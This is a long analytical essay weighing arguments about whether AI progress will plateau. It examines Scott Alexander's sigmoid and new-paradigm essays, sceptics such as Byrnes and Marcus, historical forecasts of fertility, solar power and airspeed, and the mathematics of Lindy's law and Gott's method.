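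In the comments, another researcher gives the main reply, which is that an LLM can write notes. The model can turn a useful explanation from its last layers into text, which its first layers can read when producing the next token. A chain of reasoning can therefore have far more steps than the network has layers. Reinforcement learning could also train the model to write notes that improve its later reasoning. Byrnes answers that notes are just one more textbook, which the same frozen network must read from scratch. The route is narrow, because one token from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. Whether it is too narrow is an empirical question that the missing experiment would largely answer.

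Another objection is that LLMs no longer only imitate people. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. This lets the model find methods that no human text contains. Readers at Astral Codex Ten raised this against Byrnes, and one suggested that AI companies avoid continual learning mainly because of cost and convenience. Byrnes admitted that he had been imprecise about which kinds of LLM he meant, but he believes his conclusion still holds because companies also freeze the weights after reinforcement learning. He seems right on this point, since reinforcement learning shows that LLMs can do more than copy people but not that they keep learning after release.

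AI companies are betting that this second limit won't matter. Dwarkesh gives the example of a new employee who takes six months to become useful. If a model could fit all six months of experience in its context window, it wouldn't need to change its weights. METR's comparison of its own staff with outside contractors showed that learning on the job is valuable. But Lee puts the context window of leading models at around a million tokens, and says it has hardly grown in two years.

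Companies may not need to remove the limit completely, either. The researcher who defended note-taking also argued that AI could automate AI research using existing concepts, since so many easy improvements are left. If so, Byrnes's LLM could help build the system that replaces it even if it failed at linear algebra.

Byrnes himself expects such a replacement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm and that AGI will use a different one, closer to the way the human cortex learns. This is a bigger break than LeCun's, and could mean going back to deep learning or earlier. Yet he guessed that AGI would take "probably 5–25 years". He expects the new method to need surprisingly little computing power, and he wants people to worry about it now.

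### New proofs and new dimensions

Many people make a simpler case against LLMs, that they only recombine their training data. A technical version says that they interpolate, or fill gaps between known examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this can't be right under the usual definition, which counts a new example as interpolation if it lies inside the smallest convex shape that encloses the data. Enclosing a square takes a point at each of its 4 corners and enclosing a cube takes 8, but a cube in 100 dimensions takes 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. With data in that many dimensions, nearly every new example falls outside the shape, so it isn't special for a model to go beyond its data in this sense.

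In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) defines a more demanding task, hyperpolation, as estimating a function at points outside the whole subspace that contains the data. Suppose we know that f = x² along the line y = 0. Extrapolation continues the curve to larger values of x. Hyperpolation means estimating f at a point where y is 1. The data can't settle that value because y is 0 at every known point, so x² + y², x² − y² and plain x² all fit equally well. Mathematicians faced a similar choice when they extended squaring to the complex numbers, and they made it by requiring that the ordinary rules of algebra still hold.

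Hyperpolation, Ord's concept, is a kind of generalisation. It implies no date for AGI and doesn't single out any step on the way to LLMs, since any learning system could be bad at it. A reader of Alexander's second essay used it to argue that LLMs are systematically poor at hyperpolation and that scaling won't fix this. Another reader at Astral Codex Ten replied that humans must also find it harder than other kinds of generalisation, so weakness at it is little evidence about whether LLMs can reach human level.

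The mathematics that LLMs did in 2026 is the best evidence on how far they can go beyond what people have written. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians checked it and wrote it up. In The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, a mathematician says their assumption three years earlier that LLMs could retrieve information but not think originally "has not aged well".

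On 26 October OpenAI announced a larger result, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI held back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it, because the company wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

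Hindustan Times describes two other results announced that day, for which OpenAI did release the AI's output. One proves the Kakeya conjecture for any number of dimensions, where mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three. The conjecture concerns how little area an infinitely thin needle can sweep out as it turns. The other result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true, so a model that only repeated the literature wouldn't have refuted it.

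Nobody had written these proofs down before, so retrieval can't explain them. They do combine known rules of logic and known mathematics, but so do human proofs. If that counts as "recombining", being restricted to it isn't much of a limitation.

The results are less decisive about hyperpolation, which would mean something like inventing a new concept. Before the autumn's proofs, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree LLMs hadn't come up with useful new conceptual frames. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, said he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in a 250,000-page proof from November.

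But it is too early to conclude that the proofs contain no new ideas, because hardly anyone has understood them. In September, OpenAI released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the written paper and the Lean version contained different arguments, Hindustan Times reported. If experts needed a month to notice the difference, they could easily have missed a new concept in one of the proofs.

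Marcus also replies that Alpöge, a talented mathematician, guided Claude for months, and he thinks current AI couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing like either. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 led to little outside chess. Marcus was more open-minded in October, when he allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI's new system might be a real step towards AGI.

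It is hard to tell whether the point about human guidance applies to OpenAI's proofs because, as Marcus complained in October, the company hadn't disclosed how it produced them. The comparison with Deep Blue is strained, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general model that people also use for writing and programming. LLMs also don't always need Lean to do mathematics. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad working entirely in ordinary language.

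Marcus has a stronger case when he doubts that success in mathematics will spread to other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Dwarkesh adds that the model must also be able to practise the same task thousands of times. Ordering a product online is easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand AI agents practising on its checkout page, and building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of labour. Dwarkesh thinks this is one reason AI has improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding or mathematics. The companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skill. If that skill doesn't transfer, they will have to build a training environment for each new kind of work, and some kinds, such as running a business for several years, are very hard to practise repeatedly.

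## Alexander's reply to both views

Alexander argues that the sceptics could be right that LLMs can't learn on the job, or that success in mathematics won't spread to other work, and still have no good reason to think AGI is far away. He doesn't try to settle either question.

### The argument about sigmoids

His essay on sigmoids at Astral Codex Ten is informal, but the argument has six steps:

1. No exponential trend continues forever, because every process eventually meets physical or practical limits.
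2. That fact gives no date for the end of any particular trend.
3. Forecasters who do give a date often give one that is too early.
4. The best way to forecast the end is to understand what drives the trend. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it can forecast the course of an epidemic.
5. Someone who doesn't understand the process should use Lindy's law.
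6. Anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level therefore owes either a model of AI progress or a reason for departing from Lindy's law.

The essay leaves out a step its argument needs, which is that an S-curve is reassuring only if its ceiling is below the level one fears. Alexander's own example is the total number of cases in an epidemic, which levels off after nearly everyone has caught the disease, so knowing that the curve will flatten would not comfort people in the first week. In his October letter to Steven Pinker, Alexander came close to supplying this step. He accepted that AI progress will level off but wrote that "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human level.

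This is a good reply to someone who assumes the ceiling is low, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. Stopping just short of human level would be a coincidence if AI is already close to it, but if AI is still far away, as LeCun and Marcus think, progress has much more room to stop before then.

One can also argue that AI has a ceiling near human level, because LLMs learn mainly from human writing and a system that only imitates people has nothing better to imitate. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, but mainly in fields where a computer can check the answers.

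### Birth rates

Besides the Wharton paper, Alexander supports his third step with United Nations (UN) projections of birth rates and with forecasts of solar power.

Demographers measure birth rates by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if current rates continued. In a rich country, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population steady. Alexander says the UN has kept predicting that the rate would level off in countries where it is falling steadily.

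South Korea's fertility rate, for example, fell from 1.22 in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019, according to Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024), a blog post that compares old UN projections with what happened. The UN's projections from 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 all showed the rate recovering almost at once, and the 2019 edition showed only a little more decline before a recovery. The rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the world.

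The UN's 2024 edition had the same tendency. The table combines that edition's figures, taken from the OECD's *Fertility*, with 2024 rates from Wikipedia.

| Country | UN figure for 2024 | UN forecast for 2044 | UN forecast for 2064 | Recorded rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Chile | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Colombia | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.06 |

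Colombia's fertility rate would have to rise by almost half to reach the forecast for 2044. But much of that error was already present in the UN's figure for 2024, which was half a child too high. The OECD says its figures cover the five years up to each date, which may account for some of the difference because Colombia's rate is falling fast.

The bias is also older than these examples. In 1994 the UN expected the average fertility rate across OECD countries, most of them rich, to be 2.01 in 2025. It lowered that forecast in almost every later edition, to 1.46 by 2024.

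Part of the explanation is that the UN forecasts from the shape of past curves. Since 2010 it has used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates each country's path partly from the experience of others (UN Population Division, 2020). In several Central and Eastern European countries, the fertility rate had fallen very low and then risen. Slovakia's went from 1.25 in 2004 to 1.56 in 2024. Such cases made a recovery in South Korea a reasonable guess, but the method could not account for Korean house prices or changes in women's careers.

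South Korea's fertility rate has since risen. The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026) gives 0.75 for 2024 and 0.80 for 2025, so the low point came in 2023, not in 2025 as Alexander suggests. The government's most optimistic projection for 2025 was 0.75. KIHASA, a Korean research institute, reports that births in January and February 2026 were more than 11% higher than a year earlier. It attributes part of the rebound to an increase in the number of women in their early thirties and to marriages postponed during the pandemic, so the rise may not last.

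Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of extending a trend too far. The US Census Bureau (2024) found that fertility had fallen more slowly than it had projected in Côte d'Ivoire, though faster in South Korea, Canada and Cuba. A reader at Do the Math studied the countries where most future births will happen and found that, in most of them, fertility had fallen less over the past decade than the UN anticipated.

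### Solar power

The solar forecasts come from the *World Energy Outlook* (WEO), the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy markets, and not from a "World Energy Organization", as Alexander writes. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the chart by plotting each year's forecast beside the amount of solar power the world actually installed. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), Hoekstra says the IEA had assumed every time since 2002 that the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

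The numbers support Hoekstra. The world added less than 20 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2010 and 97 GW in 2017. In the IEA's main scenario from 2018, annual additions fell gradually to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA reports that the world added 605 GW in 2025, more than six times the scenario's figure for 2035.

In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, the IEA's analysts had considered whether exponential growth would continue. They noted that annual additions had been growing by 27% a year. At that rate, additions would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, which the analysts thought would require an extraordinary amount of construction and investment. The policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India needed only about 70 GW a year.

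Growth of 27% a year from the 2017 figure would have produced 656 GW in 2025. That is close to the IEA's count, and closer still to the 664 GW estimated by SolarPower Europe, an industry association, in *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). Simply extending the exponential trend would have been much more accurate than the IEA's forecast.

Solar deployment has grown much less steadily than Alexander suggests when he writes that it grows "at the same rate" every year. Additions were 150 GW in 2021, compared with about 250 GW on the 27% trend. They grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

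One reason the IEA's projections were so wrong is that the lines on Hoekstra's chart come from scenarios in which governments keep their present policies and renew them when they expire, so it is a little unfair to read them as plain predictions. But the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, argues that the scenarios don't make sense even if policies stay the same. The cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of total production. If the world had 500 GW of panels and added 100 GW a year for fifteen years, the total would double twice, to 2,000 GW, and new panels would be roughly 40% cheaper. For the IEA's scenario to hold, buyers would have to ignore the lower price and keep installing the same amount each year.

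Other forecasters made similar mistakes. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig 2017) found that the IEA had predicted solar capacity would grow by 16–32% a year from 1998 to 2010, but it grew by an average of 38%. Growth of 38% a year multiplies capacity by 25 over ten years, while half that rate multiplies it by less than six. Even Greenpeace's forecasts were too low. Creutzig blames models that underestimated policy support and the fall in solar costs, and overestimated rival technologies.

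So the IEA missed a feedback loop, in which more sales made panels cheaper, which led to more sales. Solar is a useful precedent for AI only to the extent that AI has a feedback loop of its own.

Growth in annual solar additions stopped in 2026, at least for now. SolarPower Europe forecast in June that additions would fall by 8% to 612 GW, the first decline in more than twenty years. The 27% trend would have required more than 830 GW. China had replaced fixed prices for solar electricity with compulsory auctions. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports that China's installations in the first nine months of the year were 55% lower than in the same period of 2025. SolarPower Europe expects growth to resume in 2027, but with additions reaching only about 864 GW in 2030, well under half of what the 27% trend would give.

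The IEA had predicted a slowdown this time, too. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) describes the agency's forecast of slightly lower additions from 2026 to 2028. The forecast rested on specific policy changes in China and the United States, and the agency lowered its figures for those countries while raising them for others, including India. This suggests that the IEA wasn't right merely because it predicts a plateau every year. It did better once it had a reason for the timing, as Alexander's fourth step would lead us to expect.

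A one-year fall doesn't prove that solar has reached its ceiling. Onshore wind additions fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017, and the IEA used that decline to argue that cheap technologies can still stagnate. In 2025 the world added 159 GW of onshore and offshore wind power combined, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

### How often do early calls fail?

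Alexander put only failed forecasts in his "Hall Of Fame". They show that experts can call the end of a trend too early, even for decades, but not how often that happens. To find out, someone would have to collect forecasts of plateaus before knowing how they turned out, and then count the failures. The collection would also include successes, because the airspeed record and the price of nails did level off.

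Alexander's example, the IEA's solar forecasts, comes from a part of the agency's reports with an unusually bad record. pv magazine describes a review of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The many failed solar forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the IEA made much the same assumption each time, so the errors were far from independent.

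The failure rate also depends on how precise the forecasts are. If a trend lasts twenty years, a critic who predicts each January that it will end that year is wrong nineteen times out of twenty, while one who predicts each January that it will end within five years is right in each of the last five. Failed predictions of the exact year of a plateau are therefore poor evidence against someone who expects one within the next decade.

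Past forecasts about AI would be a better guide than those about birth rates or solar panels. In the letter to Pinker, Alexander lists doubts about further progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, before improvements that Alexander thinks proved him wrong. Some concerned very simple failures. For example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table when someone puts down two and adds another, but GPT-4 could. These cases involve the right technology, though Alexander again chose them to win an argument. They are strong evidence against treating a current model's mistakes as permanent, but weaker evidence about when progress will end.

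### Who has to prove what?

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI "will never reach some particular scary level". That is fair, because "never" is a strong claim, but few of the sceptics in this debate make it. LeCun founded a company to pursue human-level intelligence with a different approach, Marcus expects superintelligence someday, and Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible.

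Claiming that AI *may not* reach a given level by a given date takes much less support than claiming that it won't. It only requires evidence that leaves room for a plateau, as the Wharton team's 15 noisy measurements did. Claiming that AI *will* reach that level by then takes as much support as claiming that it won't, and showing that a sceptic has no model doesn't remove the need for one. The AI Futures Project tried to meet that need by publishing a model that others can criticise.

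But a sceptic who claims only that AI "may not" reach human level has much less reason to feel reassured. If the chance that AI levels off below human level is 50%, that still leaves a 50% chance that it doesn't. To justify ignoring AGI, the sceptic would need to show that it is very unlikely, and the slogan about sigmoids doesn't show that. Alexander's argument is strongest against people who conclude from "every exponential ends" that there is nothing to prepare for.

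Alexander's final demand, that people use either a full model or Lindy's law, is too restrictive. Most people know something about AI progress without having a complete model of it. A person might know that chips and electricity are becoming harder to get, but not how quickly algorithms will improve. She could start from Lindy's law and shorten the estimate because of the shortages, while somebody impressed by AI's growing role in research could lengthen it. Alexander says that forecasters understand data centres fairly well and intelligence hardly at all, so he should accept such compromises. He can reasonably ask people to explain how far they moved from the default and why.

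### The argument about new paradigms

The essay on sigmoids doesn't answer someone who thinks LLMs are the wrong technology altogether. In his essay on paradigms at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts the premise and asks how much of the existing technology would have to go. He lists the main discoveries that led to today's LLMs:

| Date | Discovery | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Simple connected units that learn by changing the strength of their connections |
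| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Extra layers of units between the input and the output |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Effective training of networks with many layers |
| 2017 | Transformer and LLM | A network design that handles text well and is easy to scale up |
| 2022 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbots | Training on people's judgments of a model's answers |
| 2024 | Chain of thought and test-time compute | More computing for each answer, so that a model can reason in steps |

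These are the branching points of his evolutionary tree. Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent common ancestor with other chatbots and a far older one with other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron.

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one and has general intelligence. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. The brain shows that some kind of neural network can produce general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that artificial ones can, or that engineers won't build AGI another way first.

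LeCun's position fits the tree, with AGI branching off somewhere between 2010 and 2017. Marcus's is harder to place, because symbolic AI isn't on the tree. The hybrid he wants would join two old branches instead of starting a new one. That might take less time than a discovery from scratch, since both parts already exist, but the dates of the transformer and deep learning are of little help in estimating how long it would take.

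Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, with a median wait of nine years. For an advance as big as deep learning, he estimates a 25% chance within five years and a median wait of sixteen. He points out that many people who think LLMs are sufficient for AGI also expect it to take about three to five years, so AGI could arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s even if the sceptics are right that LLMs are not enough.

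The 25% is the chance of a big enough advance, but AGI would also need that advance to be of the right kind. A new design might be as important as the transformer because it understands video, yet still be unable to learn on the job. If there is an even chance that the next big advance is the missing one, the 25% falls to about 12%. AGI might also need two such advances, or several years of work after the right one arrives. Alexander's reply to the worry about development time is that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly.

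These corrections lower his estimate, but they don't restore the argument he set out to refute. Someone who says AGI is too remote to worry about because it needs a new paradigm must think a suitable breakthrough is very unlikely in the next few years. Needing a breakthrough doesn't by itself make one unlikely. The argument is even weaker for critics who think only a smaller change is needed. Ge and colleagues, for example, ask whether there will be another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, but the last one on that scale was only two years old when Alexander wrote.

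### Do the two essays fit together?

The essays support each other against a sceptic who raises both objections. A new paradigm may continue the progress if LLMs level off, and LLMs may still have years of improvement left if no new paradigm is coming soon.

Yet Alexander uses Lindy's law in one essay as a reason to expect the present trend in AI progress to last, and in the other to argue that the long wait for a new paradigm could soon end. The same rule supports both conclusions because he emphasises different parts of the forecast. For the trend, he emphasises the median of seven more years, although he also gives a 22% chance that it lasts less than two. For the next transformer, he emphasises the 25% chance of an early arrival instead of the median of nine years.

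This is not a contradiction, because the end of a trend and the arrival of an invention are different events. Each essay also raises a possibility that its opponents neglect. But the two medians don't guarantee that a replacement will arrive by the time LLMs stop improving. If LLMs stopped improving in 2028 and a replacement as important as the transformer arrived in 2035, nine years after the essays, progress would stall for seven years. Alexander expects a delay of only a few months, because he thinks companies would rush to try alternatives that researchers have already proposed. Lindy's law can't support that expectation, because its estimate depends only on how long ago the last breakthrough came, not on how hard people are looking for the next one.

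## Lindy's law as a default forecast

Alexander takes the probabilities in both essays from Lindy's law, which requires knowing only how long something has lasted. But people have used the name for several different rules, and his numbers depend on which one he means.

### From a delicatessen to *Nature*

Lindy's was a New York delicatessen where people in show business gathered to talk about their trade. In *Lindy's Law*, an article for The New Republic, Goldman (1964) described their theory of how long a television comedian would last. They thought exposure used a comedian up, so one who took on a weekly programme would probably not survive the first season, while one who kept to specials and guest appearances might go on into old age. This is nearly the reverse of the modern rule, because it makes a lot of past work a bad sign for the future.

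*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the modern version of the law to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who borrowed the name in 1982. Mandelbrot claimed that a person's collected works, however large so far, will on average double. In 2012 Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, extended the idea to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan. In his version, a book that has been in print for forty years should stay in print for another forty, and if it is still in print ten years later, it should last another fifty from then.

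The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar rule without using the name. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000), a critique of Gott's method, quotes his account of how it began. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special moment in its history, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half. If a quarter of the Wall's life was over, it had 24 years left, and if three quarters was over, it had two years and eight months. It fell twenty years later. Gott published the method in Nature in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott 1993) and used it to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the human species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

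### The formula

Let t be the age of a trend, T its unknown total length, and f = t/T the fraction that is already over. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within r more years if T is at most t + r, which means that f is at least t/(t + r). So

P(ends within r years) = 1 − t/(t + r) = r/(t + r)

The chance that something of age t will end within a further time r is one half when r equals t, so the median remaining life equals the current age. The chance is 25% when r is a third of t.

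Alexander's figures follow directly from Lindy's law. Counting from 2019, the AI trend is seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The law also gives a 25% chance that the next big advance will arrive within a third of the current paradigm's age. That is three years for the transformer, which is nine years old, and 5.3 years for deep learning, which is sixteen. Alexander rounds the second figure to five. The ranges around these figures are very wide. Gott's 95% range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, so a seven-year-old trend could have anything from nine weeks to 273 years left.

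Alexander illustrates the rule with two geysers in "The Sigmoids Won't Save You." The formula gives a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago an 86% chance of erupting within the next hour, and one that last erupted 100,000 years ago a chance of about one in 900 million. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, approvingly retells a similar example from two philosophers. An astronaut lands on a planet of geysers and knows nothing about them except how long each has been erupting, which is shown on a clock in front of it. It seems reasonable to expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago.

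### Median or mean

Alexander first says that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, then says that its present age is the median forecast. Ord shows that these are different rules and can't both hold for the same thing. The general formula is

P(lasts more than r further years) = (t/(t + r))^a

This is a Pareto distribution, and the exponent a sets how quickly long survival becomes unlikely. Alexander's numbers imply a = 1. The median remaining life then equals the age, but the mean is infinite because very long survival is still likely enough to keep raising it. For example, a seven-year-old trend has a 1% chance of lasting another 693 years and a 0.1% chance of lasting almost 7,000 more.

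For any a above 1, the mean remaining life at age t is t/(a − 1). This equals the age only when a = 2, which is Mandelbrot's version of the rule. Taleb also proposed a model with a = ½, in which a thing's robustness drifts at random until it falls below a fatal level.

| Forecast | a = ½ | a = 1 (Alexander's figures) | a = 2 ("on average") |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trend changes within two years | 12% | 22% | 40% |
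| Median remaining life of the AI trend | 21 years | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| Mean remaining life of the AI trend | Infinite | Infinite | 7 years |
| 25% chance of another advance like the transformer | 7 years | 3 years | 1.4 years |
| 25% chance of another advance like deep learning | 12.4 years | 5.3 years | 2.5 years |

With a higher exponent, both the end of the present trend and the arrival of the next paradigm come sooner. If Alexander kept to the words "on average", that would weaken his case against an early plateau and strengthen his case for an early breakthrough. An exponent of ½ would have the opposite effects.

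Alexander's choice of a = 1 is sensible. It is the only exponent for which the median remaining lifetime equals the present age, and the median is the forecast with the smallest average error. The infinite mean matters little because he never uses the mean in a calculation. Ord advises caution mainly with forecasts about the far end of the distribution, such as the 1% chance of another 693 years.

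### When the rule holds

Ord shows that Lindy's law can arise from an observer's ignorance, even for things that don't get sturdier with age. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year it survives is evidence against the higher values, so our estimate of the risk falls even though the risk stays the same. If every value up to some maximum seemed equally likely at the start, the forecast approaches the formula with a = 1 as the trend continues to survive.

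Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version of this with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each year of rapid AI progress counts as a white ball, seven such years in a row give an 11% chance that rapid progress ends next year and a 20% chance that it ends within two years, which is close to Alexander's 22%.

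The rule can even describe a trend that is becoming more fragile. If the yearly risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, at an unknown rate, Ord's formula gives an exponent of 2. This assumption might suit a trend that depends on something finite, such as investors' money or electricity. In that case, 40% would be a better estimate than 22% for the chance of a change within two years.

But the Lindy effect disappears when the risk grows exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life. It also fades with time if we know that the yearly risk is above some minimum, so someone who is sure that AI progress faces at least a 10% risk of stalling every year shouldn't keep lengthening the forecast indefinitely.

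### When did the trend begin?

The formula needs an age, but AI progress has no agreed start date. Alexander admits that people choose 2019 somewhat arbitrarily, and mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. One could also start in 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or in 2024, when METR's time horizons began to grow faster.

| Starting date | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within two years | Median date of the change |
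|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |

Alexander's own explanation supports the last row. After the geyser example, he says we should measure from the last time the trend changed shape. If the faster growth since 2024 is such a change, we should measure from 2024, and the chance of another change by 2028 is 50%.

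This implies less than a 50% chance of a plateau, because the next change could be an acceleration, as the one in 2024 was. Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of a change. If speeding up and slowing down are equally likely, the chance that the next change is a slowdown and comes within two years is 25% if the trend is dated from 2024, or 11% if it is dated from 2019. A slowdown could also be mild, with time horizons doubling every eight months instead of every four, which would do little to reassure people worried about AGI.

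### One breakthrough or two

The forecast for a new paradigm depends just as much on how many breakthroughs AGI needs. Suppose advances as large as the transformer arrive at a steady but unknown rate, and the last one came t years ago. The chance of at least two more within r years is

P(at least two within r years) = (r/(t + r))²

With t = 9, this probability reaches 25% when r is 9, so the 25% date moves from three years away to nine, or from 2029 to 2035. The chance of getting both within three years is 1/16, about 6%, and the median wait is almost 22 years.

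The same formula applies if the two advances solve separate problems, such as understanding video and learning on the job, and researchers make progress on each independently. Alexander's reply is therefore much weaker against a critic who thinks LLMs need two advances rather than one.

In "New Paradigms Won't Save You", Alexander considers whether breakthroughs get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out, and that AI research has grown so fast that the next paradigm should come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. He therefore calls the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait. This is a stronger claim than the law itself supports, because the law leaves a 50% chance of waiting longer than the median.

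Alexander's own list of discoveries includes a very long wait, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, the rule would have given a 25% chance of the next big advance by 1979 and a 50% chance by 1985. It would also have given a 21% chance that the advance wouldn't come before 2010, so this one case doesn't refute the rule. Alexander points out that AI research was a far smaller field then, but the rule doesn't account for the number of researchers, so he has to add that separately.

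### The airspeed record

Alexander doesn't apply Lindy's law to the airspeed record, his own example of a trend that levelled off. The first powered aeroplane flew in 1903. On 28 July 1976, an SR-71 Blackbird spy plane flew at 3,530 km/h, which is still the official record for a crewed jet with air-breathing engines, according to New Atlas' *SR-71 successor?*. After 73 years of progress, Lindy's law gave a 2.7% chance (2/75) that progress would end within two years, but it ended with that flight. The median forecast was that records would keep rising until 2049.

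Judging the rule at the exact moment a trend stopped is a little unfair. Events given a 2.7% chance should happen about once in 37 cases, and choosing the last record guarantees that we are looking at one of those cases. The rule would have done extremely well in 1940, when flight was 37 years old and the median forecast was that progress would last until 1977.

Ord calls Lindy's law well calibrated but not always accurate. If someone predicts every year that a trend will last as long again, the predictions in the first half of its life will be too short and those in the second half too long. This balance holds for any kind of trend. Even for human lifespans, which don't follow Lindy's law, half of all such predictions would be too high and half too low, but predicting ten more years for a ten-year-old or ninety more for a ninety-year-old would usually be far off. People who argue about a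 plateau in AI want to know which half of the trend they are in, and they can't learn that from the rule's calibration over the trend's whole life.

An observer in 1976 had better evidence to forecast from than the age of aviation. The speed record set that year was only 6% higher than the 1965 record, so progress had already slowed sharply. A forecaster could also have asked what limited the engines, as Alexander recommends, though he is wrong to suppose that they were ramjets at their limit.

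A ramjet has no turbine, because the aircraft's own speed compresses the incoming air. The SR-71's J58 engine had a turbine, but at high speed it worked partly like a ramjet, sending some of its air around the turbine into the afterburner, where extra fuel burns. Some air still went through the turbine, according to Hackaday's *Quarterhorse Vs Blackbird* (2026), and the heat that the turbine could withstand limited the aircraft's speed.

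The American company Hermeus is developing an engine that would bypass its turbine at high speed and run as a true ramjet. It hopes to reach Mach 5, five times the speed of sound and about one and a half times the SR-71's record. New Atlas reports that its uncrewed prototype has reached Mach 1.21 so far. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) write in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* that the SR-71's airframe could also exceed its known top speed with new engines.

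3,500 km/h was roughly the limit of one aircraft and its engines, not of ramjets in general. Alexander's other explanation, that no country had enough reason to pay for something faster, is more convincing. A forecaster who relied on his figure for ramjets would have predicted the right speed for the wrong reason, and would have been surprised by a faster aircraft if somebody had paid for a better engine.

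### What Gott's critics object to

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's argument works only for someone who doesn't know how old a thing is. Caves imagines knocking on a stranger's door and finding a woman's fiftieth birthday party. Gott's rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. If we knew only that she was alive, we could fairly guess that she was equally likely to be in either half of her life. Once we learn that she is 50, we can compare her age with how long people usually live and see that she is probably past the middle.

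The formula holds only if the fraction of a thing's lifetime already over is independent of its age. Caves shows that this is true only when the thing has no identifiable time scale. For a person, the time scale is a human lifetime. For a Broadway play, the time scales include the time until the first reviews and the time until a star gets bored. Most human activities have several such time scales.

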